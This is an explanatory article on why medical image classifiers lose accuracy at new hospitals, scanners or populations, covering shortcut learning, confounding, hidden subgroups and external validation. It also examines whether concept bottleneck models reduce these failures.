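# Domain shift in medical image classifiers, and whether concept-based models reduce the failures

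## What an image classifier, a domain shift and a concept-based model are

A medical image classifier is a program that takes an image, such as a knee X-ray or a close-up of a mole, and returns a diagnosis, usually as a probability. Many classifiers do well on images from the hospital that supplied their training data but worse on images from elsewhere. A domain is a source of images with its own scanners, procedures, patients and labelling habits. A domain shift is a systematic difference between the images or patients a classifier was trained on and those it is used on. One proposed remedy is a concept-based model, which first scores findings that a doctor can name and check, such as a bone spur, and then works out the diagnosis from those scores alone.

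### Training and testing a classifier

Most current image classifiers are neural networks, which perform many simple arithmetic steps using a very large number of adjustable values. Developers train the network on images that each have a label, such as "malignant" or "benign" from a biopsy. The network turns an image into a probability, and a loss function measures how far that probability is from the label. The training procedure then shifts every adjustable value slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. After many rounds, the network approximates P(Y|X), the probability of label Y given image X.

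During training, a classifier can lower its loss by using any pattern in the pixels that is correlated with the label, even one unrelated to the disease. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a pneumonia detector that relies on the markers an imaging device leaves on the picture. A cue like this, which predicts the label in the training data but is not evidence of the disease, is called a shortcut. Shortcuts often arise from a confounder, a factor such as the hospital or the patient's age that is correlated with the diagnosis in the data but is not a sign of the disease. They are hard to spot in an ordinary network because it is a black-box model, meaning that it goes from image to diagnosis with no intermediate step a person can read.

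The usual test does not catch it either. Developers split their images at random into a training set, a validation set for watching progress, and a test set held back until the end. The test images are new to the network, but they come from the same machines, the same kinds of patients and the same annotators. If a device marker goes with pneumonia in the training images, it also does in the test images, and the network scores well by using it. A random split therefore measures only in-domain accuracy. Even that figure can be too high. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, point out that teams reuse the same data through many rounds of development, so information about the test set leaks into the model. They add that images in the clinic arrive without a confirmed answer, so a drop in accuracy after deployment is hard to detect.

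Researchers validate a model internally by testing it on data from the population used to develop it. To measure its out-of-domain accuracy, they validate it externally, testing the finished model on data from an institution that was not involved in its training.

The program outputs a probability, and someone has to choose the threshold above which it flags a patient. Two numbers then describe its accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients it flags, and specificity is the share of healthy patients it does not flag. If the program flags 80 of 100 diseased patients and leaves 810 of 900 healthy patients unflagged, its sensitivity is 80 per cent and its specificity is 90 per cent. A lower threshold raises sensitivity but lowers specificity, so judging the program's accuracy requires both numbers.

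The AUC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots sensitivity against one minus specificity at every possible threshold. It equals the chance that the model scores a random diseased case above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, evaluate a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. On 894 women from a later study, its AUC was 0.91, which means that in about 91 of every 100 pairs of one malignant and one benign tumour, it ranked the malignant one higher. No AUC is high enough to prove a model useful by itself, because the AUC depends only on the order of the model's probabilities. They also show that dividing every probability by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged but put even a woman at extreme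 risk below any sensible threshold for major surgery.

### Kinds of domain shift

Two hospitals can differ in their images, in their patients' diseases, or in how the images relate to the diseases. Four kinds of change matter most, and they require different fixes.

In covariate shift, the images change, so P(X) differs, but P(Y|X) stays the same. Castro and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a brain-tumour model trained on scans from a high-resolution 3-tesla research magnet and then used on ordinary 1.5-tesla hospital scanners. The correct reading of a given scan would be the same in both places, so the shift would not harm a model that had learned P(Y|X) perfectly. Real networks learn P(Y|X) only for the kinds of images they were trained on, and they are not guaranteed to work on other kinds.

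Prevalence shift, or label shift, is a change in how common the disease is, P(Y), while the appearance of each disease class, P(X|Y), stays the same. Suppose half the patients in a specialist clinic have the disease, compared with one in ten people in a screening programme. By Bayes' rule, an image that is correctly given an 80 per cent probability of disease in the clinic should be given only about 31 per cent in the screening programme. A developer who knows the new prevalence can calculate this correction without retraining the model.

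Domain shift is harder to correct for when the disease itself looks different across domains, so that P(X|Y) changes. Tumours, for instance, can differ in form between demographic groups. Castro and colleagues call this manifestation shift and see no way to correct for it without strong assumptions about the differences.

Labelling may change too. The same image can get different labels at two centres if senior radiologists grade the scans at one and trainees grade them at the other, or if the centres use slightly different grading scales. Here P(Y|X) changes, and the model's answers are wrong by the new centre's standard even if the images and patients are the same. The remedy is relabelling, which is tedious. Many authors call this "concept shift", but it has nothing to do with the concepts in concept-based models, so "annotation shift" is a less confusing name.

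These categories overlap. A new scanner changes how both diseased and healthy patients look in images, so it changes P(X|Y) as well as P(X), and Abdelsamea and colleagues accordingly mention imaging devices under both headings. Castro and colleagues separate the cases by adding a third variable, Z, for the patient's real anatomy, which the image measures imperfectly. A new scanner changes P(X|Z), the way anatomy turns into pixels, while a disease that takes another form changes P(Z|Y). The distinction matters for concept-based models because a concept such as a bone spur belongs to Z and doesn't depend on the scanner, but the model has to detect it from X alone.

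At a new site, several shifts usually occur together, and the model's output may not show which ones are present. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) notes that a change of scanner and a change in prevalence can affect a model's scores in much the same way. Simple recalibration of the scores corrects for the change in prevalence but assumes that no other shift is present.

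### Concept bottleneck models

A concept, in this field, is a finding that a clinician can name and check in the image. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, gave the best-known concept-based design its current form, reviving an older idea from face and animal recognition. The model computes

y = f(g(x)),

where x is the image, g is the concept detector, which turns the image into one score per concept, and f is the label head, which turns those scores into a diagnosis. The label head receives the scores and nothing else, hence "bottleneck". In their main medical example the images were knee X-rays, the concepts were ten findings such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and the diagnosis was a four-level grade of osteoarthritis. They built the model from an ordinary network by resizing one layer to ten units and adding a loss term that pulled each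 unit towards the radiologist's reading of its finding.

The label head is usually linear, meaning it multiplies each concept score by a weight, adds the results and adds a constant. In an invented example, the detector scores a knee X-ray 0.7 for joint-space narrowing, 0.9 for bone spur and 0.2 for calcification. The weights for severe arthritis are 2, 3 and 1, and the constant is −3. The sum is 1.4 + 2.7 + 0.2 − 3 = 1.3, which the standard logistic function converts into a probability of 79 per cent, so the model predicts severe arthritis. If a radiologist sees that the supposed spur is an artefact and sets its score to 0, the sum falls to −1.4 and the probability to 20 per cent, so the model no longer predicts severe arthritis.

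The radiologist's correction is called an intervention. A person changes a concept score while the model is in use, and the model recomputes the diagnosis. Koh and colleagues simulated this on the knee X-rays by filling in the recorded values of two findings, and the typical error fell from above 0.4 to 0.3 on a grade that runs from 0 to 3. The correction helps only that patient, because it doesn't change the model's weights and the detector can make the same mistake on the next X-ray.

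There are three ways to train the two parts.

- In independent training, developers fit the concept detector to the annotated concepts and, separately, fit the label head to the true concept values. The label head meets the detector's imperfect scores only once the model is in use.
- In sequential training they fit the detector first, freeze it, and then fit the label head to the scores it actually produces. The head can thus learn to discount a finding that the detector reads badly.
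- In joint training they fit both at once, minimising the diagnosis error plus λ times the concept error. With λ close to zero the concepts hardly matter and the result is an ordinary black box.

Without human correction, the three training methods had similar accuracy on the knee X-rays. The error was 0.435 for independent training and 0.418 for the other two, against 0.441 for a standard network, so the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy. It did on a bird-identification task, where the standard network got 17.5 per cent of species wrong and the bottlenecks between 20 and 24 per cent. Independent training had the highest error of the three methods on the knees, but it gave the best results when a person corrected all ten findings, since its label head had learned from true values.

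Concept-based models rest on the assumption that, once the concepts are known, the image holds no further information about the diagnosis. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 100 papers, states this assumption formally. Clinical checklists rarely satisfy it. If a checklist omits a finding that matters, either the model is less accurate or the scores for other concepts carry the missing information, which is called concept leakage. For the early models, experts annotated the concepts in every training image. Many newer ones use a language model to propose the findings and a vision-language model, trained on captioned pictures, to score them.

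### Designs that resemble a bottleneck

Several other methods promise a diagnosis that a doctor can follow, and papers do not always keep them apart.

A post-hoc method explains a classifier after training, without changing it. The most familiar kind produces a heatmap, which colours the regions of an image that most influenced the output. A heatmap doesn't identify the finding, so a bright patch over the knee joint could reflect a spur, a narrowed gap or a smudge on the plate. Other post-hoc methods search a trained network's internal activity for a pattern that tracks a named concept, such as "bone spur". *Self-eXplainable AI for Medical Image Analysis* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reviews the doubts about post-hoc methods, chiefly that an explanation computed separately may not match what the classifier actually did. Koh and colleagues also observe that even with a pattern that tracks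 "bone spur", nobody knows how to intervene on that one concept inside the network without changing the rest.

Despite its name, the post-hoc concept bottleneck model changes how the diagnosis is made. In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) freeze a trained network. For each concept, they collect example images with and without the finding (50 pairs in their experiments) and find the direction in the network's internal representation that best separates the two groups. An image's position along that direction is its score for the concept, and a new linear layer predicts the diagnosis from the scores. When the concepts were eight skin findings, the layer's weights made medical sense, with blue-whitish veils and irregular streaks counting towards malignancy and regular streaks counting against it.

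The method greatly reduces the annotation needed, but the model inherits whatever the frozen network had learned. The paper describes the eight-concept model as matching the original on two collections of skin images. Its AUC is close to the original's on one (0.947 against 0.963) but well below it on the other (0.736 against 0.821). A hybrid version raises the lower score to 0.801 by adding a second path from the network's representation straight to the diagnosis, so the diagnosis no longer depends on the concepts alone. *AnyBottle* (2026) trains a bottleneck to copy a black-box model, which carries a related risk. If the original relies on a shortcut, a faithful copy may reproduce it instead of exposing it.

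A prototype model compares parts of a new image with example parts it learned in training, and bases its diagnosis on the similarity scores. A doctor can look at the matching examples, and in one evaluation that Hou and colleagues cite, radiologists were highly satisfied with such explanations for breast masses. But the examples usually aren't labeled with the features they represent, so the model can show that a mass resembles an earlier one without identifying whether they share a spiculated margin, tissue density or film grain.

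Researchers disagree about whether concept-based models, whose reasoning people can read, also perform reliably at new hospitals. Some argue that clinical findings mean the same thing everywhere, so a classifier that relies only on them avoids the false cues of its training site. Sceptics reply that a concept detector is itself an image classifier, trained on the same images and prone to the same failures. Others expect more from broader training data and from foundation models (large models pretrained on broad data and reused for many tasks) than from any new architecture. Some would keep the concepts even without a gain in accuracy, because they let people find and correct errors. The dispute is largely over two factual questions: whether models still recognise the findings accurately at new sites, and what produces the gains that concept-based models show on benchmarks.

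## How classifiers fail at a new hospital, on a new scanner or in a new population

A classifier that loses accuracy at a new site may have relied on a shortcut that isn't correlated with the disease there. Or it may have learned real signs of the disease, but only as they appear on the scanners at its training site. Sometimes it still ranks patients well and only its decision threshold is wrong. Most of the well-known cases involve shortcuts, which ordinary training encourages.

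### Why training favours shortcuts

A shortcut is often easier for a classifier to learn than the signs of a disease. The metal marker that a technician places beside the patient looks much the same in every X-ray from one hospital, while pneumonia varies in position, size and density and can be barely visible. Using either one lowers the training loss if it predicts the label.

Once a network has learned the easy cue, training pushes it less towards the hard one. With cross-entropy, the usual loss function for classifiers, each training step moves an image's score in proportion to the gap between the label (1 for diseased, 0 for healthy) and the predicted probability. Suppose half the images show disease, and a marker appears on 95 per cent of the diseased images and 5 per cent of the healthy ones. A network that outputs 0.5 for everything has a gap of 0.5 on every image. A network that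 has learned only the marker outputs 0.95 or 0.05, and its average gap is about 0.1. The gap is still large on the one image in twenty where the marker and the label disagree, but a large network can memorise those images. If the marker matches the label perfectly, the gap shrinks almost to zero, and training hardly pushes the network to learn the signs of disease.

Stopping training when validation accuracy levels off is the standard precaution against memorising, but it doesn't help here because the validation images contain the same marker.

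Some shortcuts are invisible to people. Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, randomly shuffled the pixels of X-rays before training networks on them. Shuffling destroys the anatomy and preserves only the number of pixels at each brightness, so a network that needed anatomy would have scored an AUC of 0.5. The networks still scored 0.63 on a large collection from Boston and 0.80 on a COVID-19 collection. On shuffled X-rays from other sources, the same networks scored between 0.45 and 0.53, so most of what they had learned was specific to the collection they were trained on. Overall brightness could still carry some real information, since fluid whitens a lung on an X-ray. An ordinary network trained on the intact COVID-19 images had an AUC of 0.99 on new images from the same collection and 0.64 on images from elsewhere.

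### The hospital as a shortcut

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) tested whether X-ray classifiers work at outside hospitals, which they believed no one had done before. They used 112,120 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from a hospital network in Indiana. A pneumonia classifier trained at NIH had an AUC of 0.750 on new NIH images and 0.695 at Mount Sinai. One trained at Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.802 on new images there and 0.717 at NIH. Neither classifier did significantly worse in Indiana than at its training site, but Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, too few to detect a modest drop.

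The team also trained a classifier on images from both large hospitals. It scored 0.931 on a mixed test set from the two and 0.815 on images from Indiana. The 0.931 overstated its performance even at the hospitals it was trained on, because it scored only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone, about the same as the single-hospital classifiers. The mixed set was easier because 34.2 per cent of Mount Sinai's X-rays were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2 per cent of NIH's. Mount Sinai supplied more than nine in ten of the pneumonia cases and NIH about eight in ten of the rest. A rule that used only the hospital, ranking every Mount Sinai image as more likely to show pneumonia than every NIH image, scored 0.861.

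A network can easily apply a rule based on which hospital an image came from. Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify the hospital, and it was right for 99.95 per cent of NIH test images and 99.98 per cent of Mount Sinai ones. Metal markers in the corners helped, but the network didn't need them. When the team divided each of 100 NIH images into 49 regions, the network could identify the hospital with at least 95 per cent certainty from any one of about 36 regions, on average.

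The team tested whether pneumonia classifiers use this by building five training cohorts of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Overall prevalence was 5 per cent in every cohort, and only the split of pneumonia cases between the hospitals changed.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC, both hospitals together | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
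| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

Knowing the hospital does not help predict pneumonia in the balanced cohort, but in the most unequal cohorts it alone gives an AUC of about 0.76. The classifiers' scores at the hospitals they were trained on rose with this imbalance, but their scores in Indiana did not. It is less certain whether the unequal cohorts made the classifiers worse in Indiana, because with 39 cases the margins of error overlap.

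This experiment is better evidence than the drops between single hospitals, which have other possible causes. For instance, Mount Sinai's labelling software counted an X-ray as positive even if the radiologist only mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, while the other two sites used stricter rules. In the five cohorts, the labelling rules stayed the same and only the prevalence changed.

A classifier trained and used at a single hospital can still have this problem. A network could tell Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency department's without error. Pneumonia was more common among the inpatients (41.1 against 32.8 per cent), so a classifier could predict it partly by recognising the department. The two departments used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and one of them stored its images with black and white inverted. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they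 went back and looked at the images.

### Data sources merged by disease

Confounding is worst when all the diseased images come from one source and all the healthy ones from another. Several teams built COVID-19 datasets this way in 2020. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) recreated such a dataset in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, combining 408 COVID-19 X-rays, mostly cropped from figures in scientific papers, with the 112,120 NIH X-rays, all taken before the pandemic. Their classifier did very well on held-out images from the same dataset but lost half its predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain.

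The classifier trained on the Spanish data also did well on its own held-out images and poorly on the other dataset. They had expected it to work better because its positive and negative images came from one region. But the positives came from several hospitals and the negatives from just one, in different years, and those differences were apparently enough to cause the failure.

DeGrave and colleagues then looked for the cues using heatmaps, which often highlighted the letters marking the patient's left or right side, the edges of the image, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. They also trained a generative network to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. The network changed the cloudiness of the lungs, which is a real sign of COVID-19, but it also added or removed side markers and altered the image borders.

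Both methods only suggest what the classifier used, so the team tested it by editing images. In one pair of X-rays, swapping the side markers raised the log odds of COVID-19 for the negative patient by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. Moving a negative patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they tended to appear in the positive images, raised the log odds by 6.57.

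The drop in performance persisted when DeGrave and colleagues relabelled the Spanish data, counting patients as positive only if a radiologist had seen evidence of COVID-19. They did this because the classifier might have learned real signs of the disease that the Spanish patients didn't show. The published figures probably favoured striking cases, while Spanish patients counted as positive after a laboratory test, even with clear lungs. The drop also persisted with simpler networks, so network size wasn't the cause.

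The external test may still have overstated performance. The difference in shoulder position was also present in the Spanish data, so a classifier could exploit it at both sites. Networks could also accurately identify a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at either site, and both can correlate with COVID-19 status. External validation can't reveal a shortcut that also works at the new hospital, because it causes no drop in performance there.

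### Patients and care processes in the pixels

A hospital's routines also leave traces in its images. Staff send sicker patients to particular rooms and machines, and mark their scans as urgent. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) collected 23,602 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai's hospitals, 3 per cent of them with a fracture. They tried to predict 20 things from each image: the fracture, five facts about the patient, such as age and a recent fall, and 14 about the care process, such as the scanner and the priority of the order. All 20 predictions beat chance, with an AUC of 1.00 for the model of scanner, 0.79 for the order's priority and 0.78 for the fracture.

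To see how much the fracture prediction owed to the other variables, they chose comparison patients without fractures who increasingly resembled the fracture patients:

- With randomly chosen comparison patients, the AUC was 0.77.
- Matching on age and sex left it at 0.76.
- Matching on all the patient variables, including pain and falls, lowered it to 0.67.
- Matching on the care-process variables as well lowered it to 0.52, which is no better than guessing.

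The classifier had apparently not learned to see fractures at all. Checking age and sex alone, as many teams might, would have missed this.

However, the study's design made that result more likely. Badgeley and colleagues took a network pretrained on everyday photographs, reduced its output to ten numbers per X-ray and fitted a simple fracture model to those numbers. The scanner's model was the best predictor of eight of the ten, so the fracture model had good information about scanners but little about bones. It also had only 572 fracture images to learn from.

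The team used the same test to reanalyse a better-built hip-fracture model from Adelaide, which located the hip joint, cropped the image to it and examined it at high resolution. Its training set was larger and had a higher share of fractures. Its AUC was 0.99 with both random and matched comparison patients, though the Adelaide records allowed matching on fewer variables. An ordinary network therefore need not rely on shortcuts, and cropping away the edges of the image may remove some of them.

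A program working alone could reasonably use patient information, such as old age and a fall. But if a radiologist already knows about the fall and treats the program's score as independent evidence, they count the fall twice.

### Treatment traces and hidden subgroups

A classifier can perform well on average but badly for a particular group of patients. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) call this hidden stratification, where a single label, such as "lung cancer", covers several visually different kinds of case that are not labelled separately.

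A striking example is pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in the NIH collection. Doctors treat it by inserting a chest drain, a tube that is easy to see on an X-ray. A radiologist reviewing a classifier's errors noticed that many of the missed cases had no drain, and then labelled the test set for drains. The overall AUC was 0.87, but it was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Eighty per cent of the pneumothorax cases had a drain. A detector could help patients without a drain most, since an untreated pneumothorax can kill.

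This hidden weakness can become obvious when the classifier is used in another department. Patients with a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) arrive at an emergency department without a chest drain, so nearly all the pneumothorax cases there would belong to the group on which the classifier did badly. Pneumothorax can itself serve as a concept, and labelling it didn't stop the network from learning to rely on the drain.

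Hidden stratification can also arise without a shortcut. The Adelaide hip-fracture model had an AUC of 0.994 and detected 98.1 per cent of fractures overall, but only 90.0 per cent of the subtle ones and 91.1 per cent of those in a less common location. Those fractures were rare or hard to see, and the model would be less sensitive at a hospital that receives more of them.

Experts can find the subgroups by labelling them in advance, but only those they think of. They can also review errors, which is how the drains were noticed, or use software to group similar images. Simple clustering of the pneumothorax cases produced one cluster with few errors, in which 84 per cent of the images had drains, and one with many errors, in which 17 per cent did. On a collection of bone and joint X-rays, clustering failed to separate the subgroups that the experts already knew about.

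Newer models that learn from images paired with text still have this problem. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) compares several of them on pneumothorax, and all but one did better on images with drains than on images without them. For those models, the difference ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 in precision, adjusted for how common the disease is.

Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, trained a new final layer for one such model, MedCLIP, and found a much smaller gap. The AUC was 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. Among patients without a pneumothorax, the model was also more confident about images with a drain than about those without. But the drain labels for these patients came from software, which had missed a drain in three of the five images the team checked by eye.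 Both the small gap and the signs of a shortcut are therefore uncertain.

Records often don't identify the relevant groups. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) still treats this as an open problem, because most training methods that protect the worst-served group need someone to define the groups first.

### Demographic shortcuts

Networks can also predict a patient's age, sex and recorded race from an X-ray. If a disease is more common in one group at the training hospital, a model may use group membership as a shortcut for diagnosing it. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models on the Boston chest X-rays, varying the diagnosis, the training method and the settings. They compared how often the models underdiagnosed patients in different groups, meaning that they missed a disease or declared an ill patient healthy.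 The largest gaps, up to 30 percentage points, were between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100.

The team then froze each model and tested how well its internal features predicted the patient's group. Models whose features predicted age better also had larger gaps between age groups when classifying X-rays as free of disease, with a correlation of 0.82. The pattern held for several diagnoses and groups, but it doesn't prove that the models used a shortcut, because a model can encode a patient's age without using it.

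At the training hospital, two kinds of training method closed a 20-point gap between age groups in detecting an enlarged heart, with little change in AUC. One kind gives more weight to the group on which the classifier performs worst, and the other penalises features that reveal group membership.

Making the models fairer in Boston did not reliably make them fairer elsewhere. Yang and colleagues tested the models on five other collections, from the United States, Spain and Vietnam, and examined 16 combinations of diagnosis and patient group. In five combinations, the models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair on the other collections. In three more, fairness in Boston had a weak positive correlation with fairness elsewhere. Overall accuracy carried over much more consistently, so a hospital that checked only overall accuracy could miss a loss of fairness.

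A model trained at Stanford to recognise X-rays without disease performed almost equally well for men and women there. In Boston, the share of ill patients it wrongly classified as healthy rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men. Nobody at Stanford could have adjusted the model for this difference in advance.

Models whose features contained the least information about a patient's demographic group tended to be the fairest at new sites. Choosing a model on this basis worked better than choosing the one with the smallest fairness gap at the original site. But removing demographic information isn't always right, because sex, for example, causes real differences in breast cancer risk.

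Larger models haven't eliminated these gaps. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports that a leading chest X-ray foundation model underdiagnosed female, younger and Black patients across five public datasets. The gaps were larger than those in board-certified radiologists' diagnoses.

### New scanners and stains

A classifier can fail on a new scanner even if its training data contained no shortcut, because the scanner may show the same lung with a brightness, contrast and texture that did not appear in the training images.

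Menéndez Fernández-Miranda, Marqués Fraguela and colleagues (2024), in *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers*, separated some of the causes. They trained a COVID-19 classifier on 300 chest X-rays from one model of Fujifilm machine at one Spanish hospital. Half the patients had COVID-19, so neither the hospital nor the machine could predict the diagnosis. They then tested the classifier on four sets of 94 images, changing more about the source each time:

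- At a second hospital with the same model of machine, the AUC was 0.098 lower than at the first.
- On a Carestream machine at the second hospital, which processes images differently, it was 0.189 lower.
- On a General Electric machine there, it was 0.335 lower, which left the classifier guessing.

The General Electric machine also has a linear response function, the rule by which a detector converts the radiation it receives into brightness, while the other two machines have logarithmic ones. The team considers this the most important factor, but the General Electric machine's other processing also differed, so the study can't isolate the effect of the response function. The samples were small, and the study included only one model of machine from each manufacturer.

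When the team grouped the images by the network's internal features, the groups matched the three manufacturers rather than the diagnoses. Cropping out the metal markers made no difference. The classifier's heatmaps highlighted the cloudy areas of the lungs, as a radiologist would hope. This suggests that the classifier failed even though it had learned a real sign of disease.

However, heatmaps are weak evidence for that. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks on the NIH images and tested them on images from Stanford and Hanoi. For one network, heatmaps concentrated on the chest were associated with slightly more errors at NIH but fewer in Hanoi. Adding the heatmap measure to an error detector based on the network's confidence did not raise the detector's AUC by more than 0.011 at any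 of the three sites.

Pathology has a similar problem because laboratories stain tissue for the microscope with different recipes, so the colours vary. Chai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, tested six pathology foundation models and an older network, ResNet50, on 14 types of soft-tissue tumour. They trained a classifier on each model's output, using slides stained at one London hospital, then tested each classifier on new slides from that hospital's laboratory and on 813 slides from many laboratories, all scanned on the same make of scanner.

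Every model lost accuracy on the slides from many laboratories. Averaged over the tumour types, accuracy fell from 93.9 to 84.2 per cent for UNI-v2, the most accurate model on in-domain slides, from 93.2 to 86.9 per cent for TITAN, and from 82.1 to 46.6 per cent for ResNet50. The foundation models were clearly more robust. The two test sets contained different patients, so harder cases may explain part of the drop. Adding just 121 slides from varied laboratories to the training data significantly improved four of the seven models, including UNI-v2 and ResNet50, which suggests that unfamiliar stains caused much of the drop.

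Scanners by themselves may now matter less in pathology. In *Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model*, a lung cancer model had AUCs of 0.870, 0.877 and 0.884 on slides from one hospital system scanned on three different machines. At two other hospitals it scored 0.772 and 0.808, on fewer than 100 slides each. But the result for an individual case can still change with the scanner. *Deep Learning Predicts EGFR Mutation Status from Histology Images* tests another lung cancer model on the same specimens scanned on six machines, and the model's predictions for five of the machines agreed in 90.4 per cent of cases.

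### Thresholds that no longer fit

A classifier can also fail while its AUC stays high. In a 2026 study by Chapagai and colleagues, one network's average AUC over eight findings fell only from 0.857 at NIH to 0.824 at Stanford. Over a slightly different set of findings, it rose from 0.829 at NIH to 0.893 in Hanoi. The researchers attribute the rise to cleaner labels, since five radiologists had agreed on the Hanoi labels while software had extracted the NIH ones from written reports.

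The thresholds chosen at NIH transferred much less well. At Stanford, the same network's sensitivity for oedema, or fluid in the lungs, fell from 42.4 to 0.8 per cent. It missed nearly every case, even though it still usually ranked patients with oedema above those without it, with an AUC over 0.82. Its sensitivity for an enlarged heart fell from 40.9 to 13.6 per cent. But the other network's sensitivity for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, rose from 49.5 to 70.0 per cent.

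Oedema was far more common in the Stanford test set than at NIH, but that alone can't explain the missed cases. Sensitivity is measured only on patients who have the condition, so a change in prevalence doesn't affect it if their images look the same. The Stanford patients with oedema must have received lower scores, whether because of the machines, the kind of oedema or what the radiologists counted as oedema. A hospital with enough labelled cases of its own can choose a new threshold without retraining the network.

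A concept bottleneck model scores findings such as oedema and an enlarged heart, and its label head then uses those scores to make a diagnosis. If the scores fall at a new hospital, the label head's weights and constant no longer fit them, and the diagnosis can be wrong even if the concept detector ranks patients correctly on every finding.

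## How the loss of accuracy is measured

The most direct measurement is external validation, in which researchers compare a model's score at an outside institution with its score on held-out images from the training site. This measures performance on real patients, but only at that institution, and researchers can't tell from the size of a drop what caused it. They can also leave each hospital out of training in turn and test the model there, look for the group of patients on which the model performs worst, or deliberately alter images to expose a particular weakness.

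### How often and how far accuracy falls

Most published models do worse on external images than on internal ones, usually by a modest amount and occasionally by a lot. *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) reviewed 86 algorithms and found that 81 per cent did worse on external images. On a scale from 0 to 1, the loss was at least 0.05 for 49 per cent of the 86 and at least 0.10 for 24 per cent. None of the study characteristics examined was associated with the size of the loss.

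Kelly, Judge and colleagues (2022), in *Radiology artificial intelligence*, found an average fall in accuracy of 6 per cent across the 77 studies from 2015 to 2019 that allowed a comparison. The results ranged from a 4 per cent gain to a 44 per cent loss. Because 60 of the 77 studies reported a fall of 10 per cent or less, the team suspects that poor external results often go unpublished, which would make the true average fall larger.

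Newer reviews give a similar range. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) reports a median loss of accuracy of 0.064 across 27 externally validated studies, with the middle half of the losses between 0.031 and 0.118. *A Systematic Review of Cross-Population Shifts in Medical Imaging Analysis* reports losses of 10 to 25 per cent on unseen populations, but it selected studies that aimed to solve this problem. By contrast, *Magnetic Resonance Imaging–Based Artificial Intelligence in Predicting Prostate Cancer Biochemical Recurrence* pools models that predict whether prostate cancer will return and finds an AUC of 0.86 internally and 0.84 externally, a difference well within the margin of error.

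*Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues, 2025) found only six studies of CT or MRI that met its criteria, with a median fall in AUC of about 0.03. Its conclusion that specificity suffers most rests largely on one study. Of the four studies that reported specificity in both internal and external tests, two showed a rise and one a fall of one percentage point. The fourth tested a detector of neck fractures on an older group of trauma patients, and specificity fell from 94 to 70 per cent while sensitivity barely changed (85 to 86 per cent). The external test had only 50 scans without a fracture, so the margin of error around 70 per cent runs from about 56 to 81 per cent, which is still far below 94.

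These reviews describe only externally tested models, and most models are never tested externally. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) confirms independent external validation in 173 of 705 studies. *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging* reports it in 2 of 61. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* counts 40 of 213, but most of those 40 trained on one public benchmark and tested on another, which was sometimes a later edition of the first.

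### When the external test is too easy or not external

An external dataset may contain easier cases than the training site's. In *Most imaging AI algorithms perform unimpressively in external validation exercises*, Pearson cites Yu and colleagues' example of a public breast ultrasound collection made up of very straightforward cases. *Imaging-based machine learning for the diagnosis and prognosis of uveal melanoma*, a review of models for an eye cancer, includes one model whose AUC rose from 0.864 internally to 0.931 externally, possibly because the share of lesions that turned cancerous differed between the two patient groups. *Systematic scoping review of external validation studies of AI pathology models* reports external AUCs as high as 0.999 for distinguishing two types of lung cancer, but most of its 22 studies used restricted datasets.

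Accuracy loss is also hard to measure in foundation models, because their pretraining data may include the test set. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026) examines models that screen chest X-rays for tuberculosis. The developers of one model, CheXficient, had trained it on VinDr-CXR, a Vietnamese X-ray collection, so that collection can't be used to test it independently. The other foundation models aren't documented well enough to show whether they have the same problem. An ordinary network in the same study was nearly perfect on held-back images from its training source but much worse on two outside collections.

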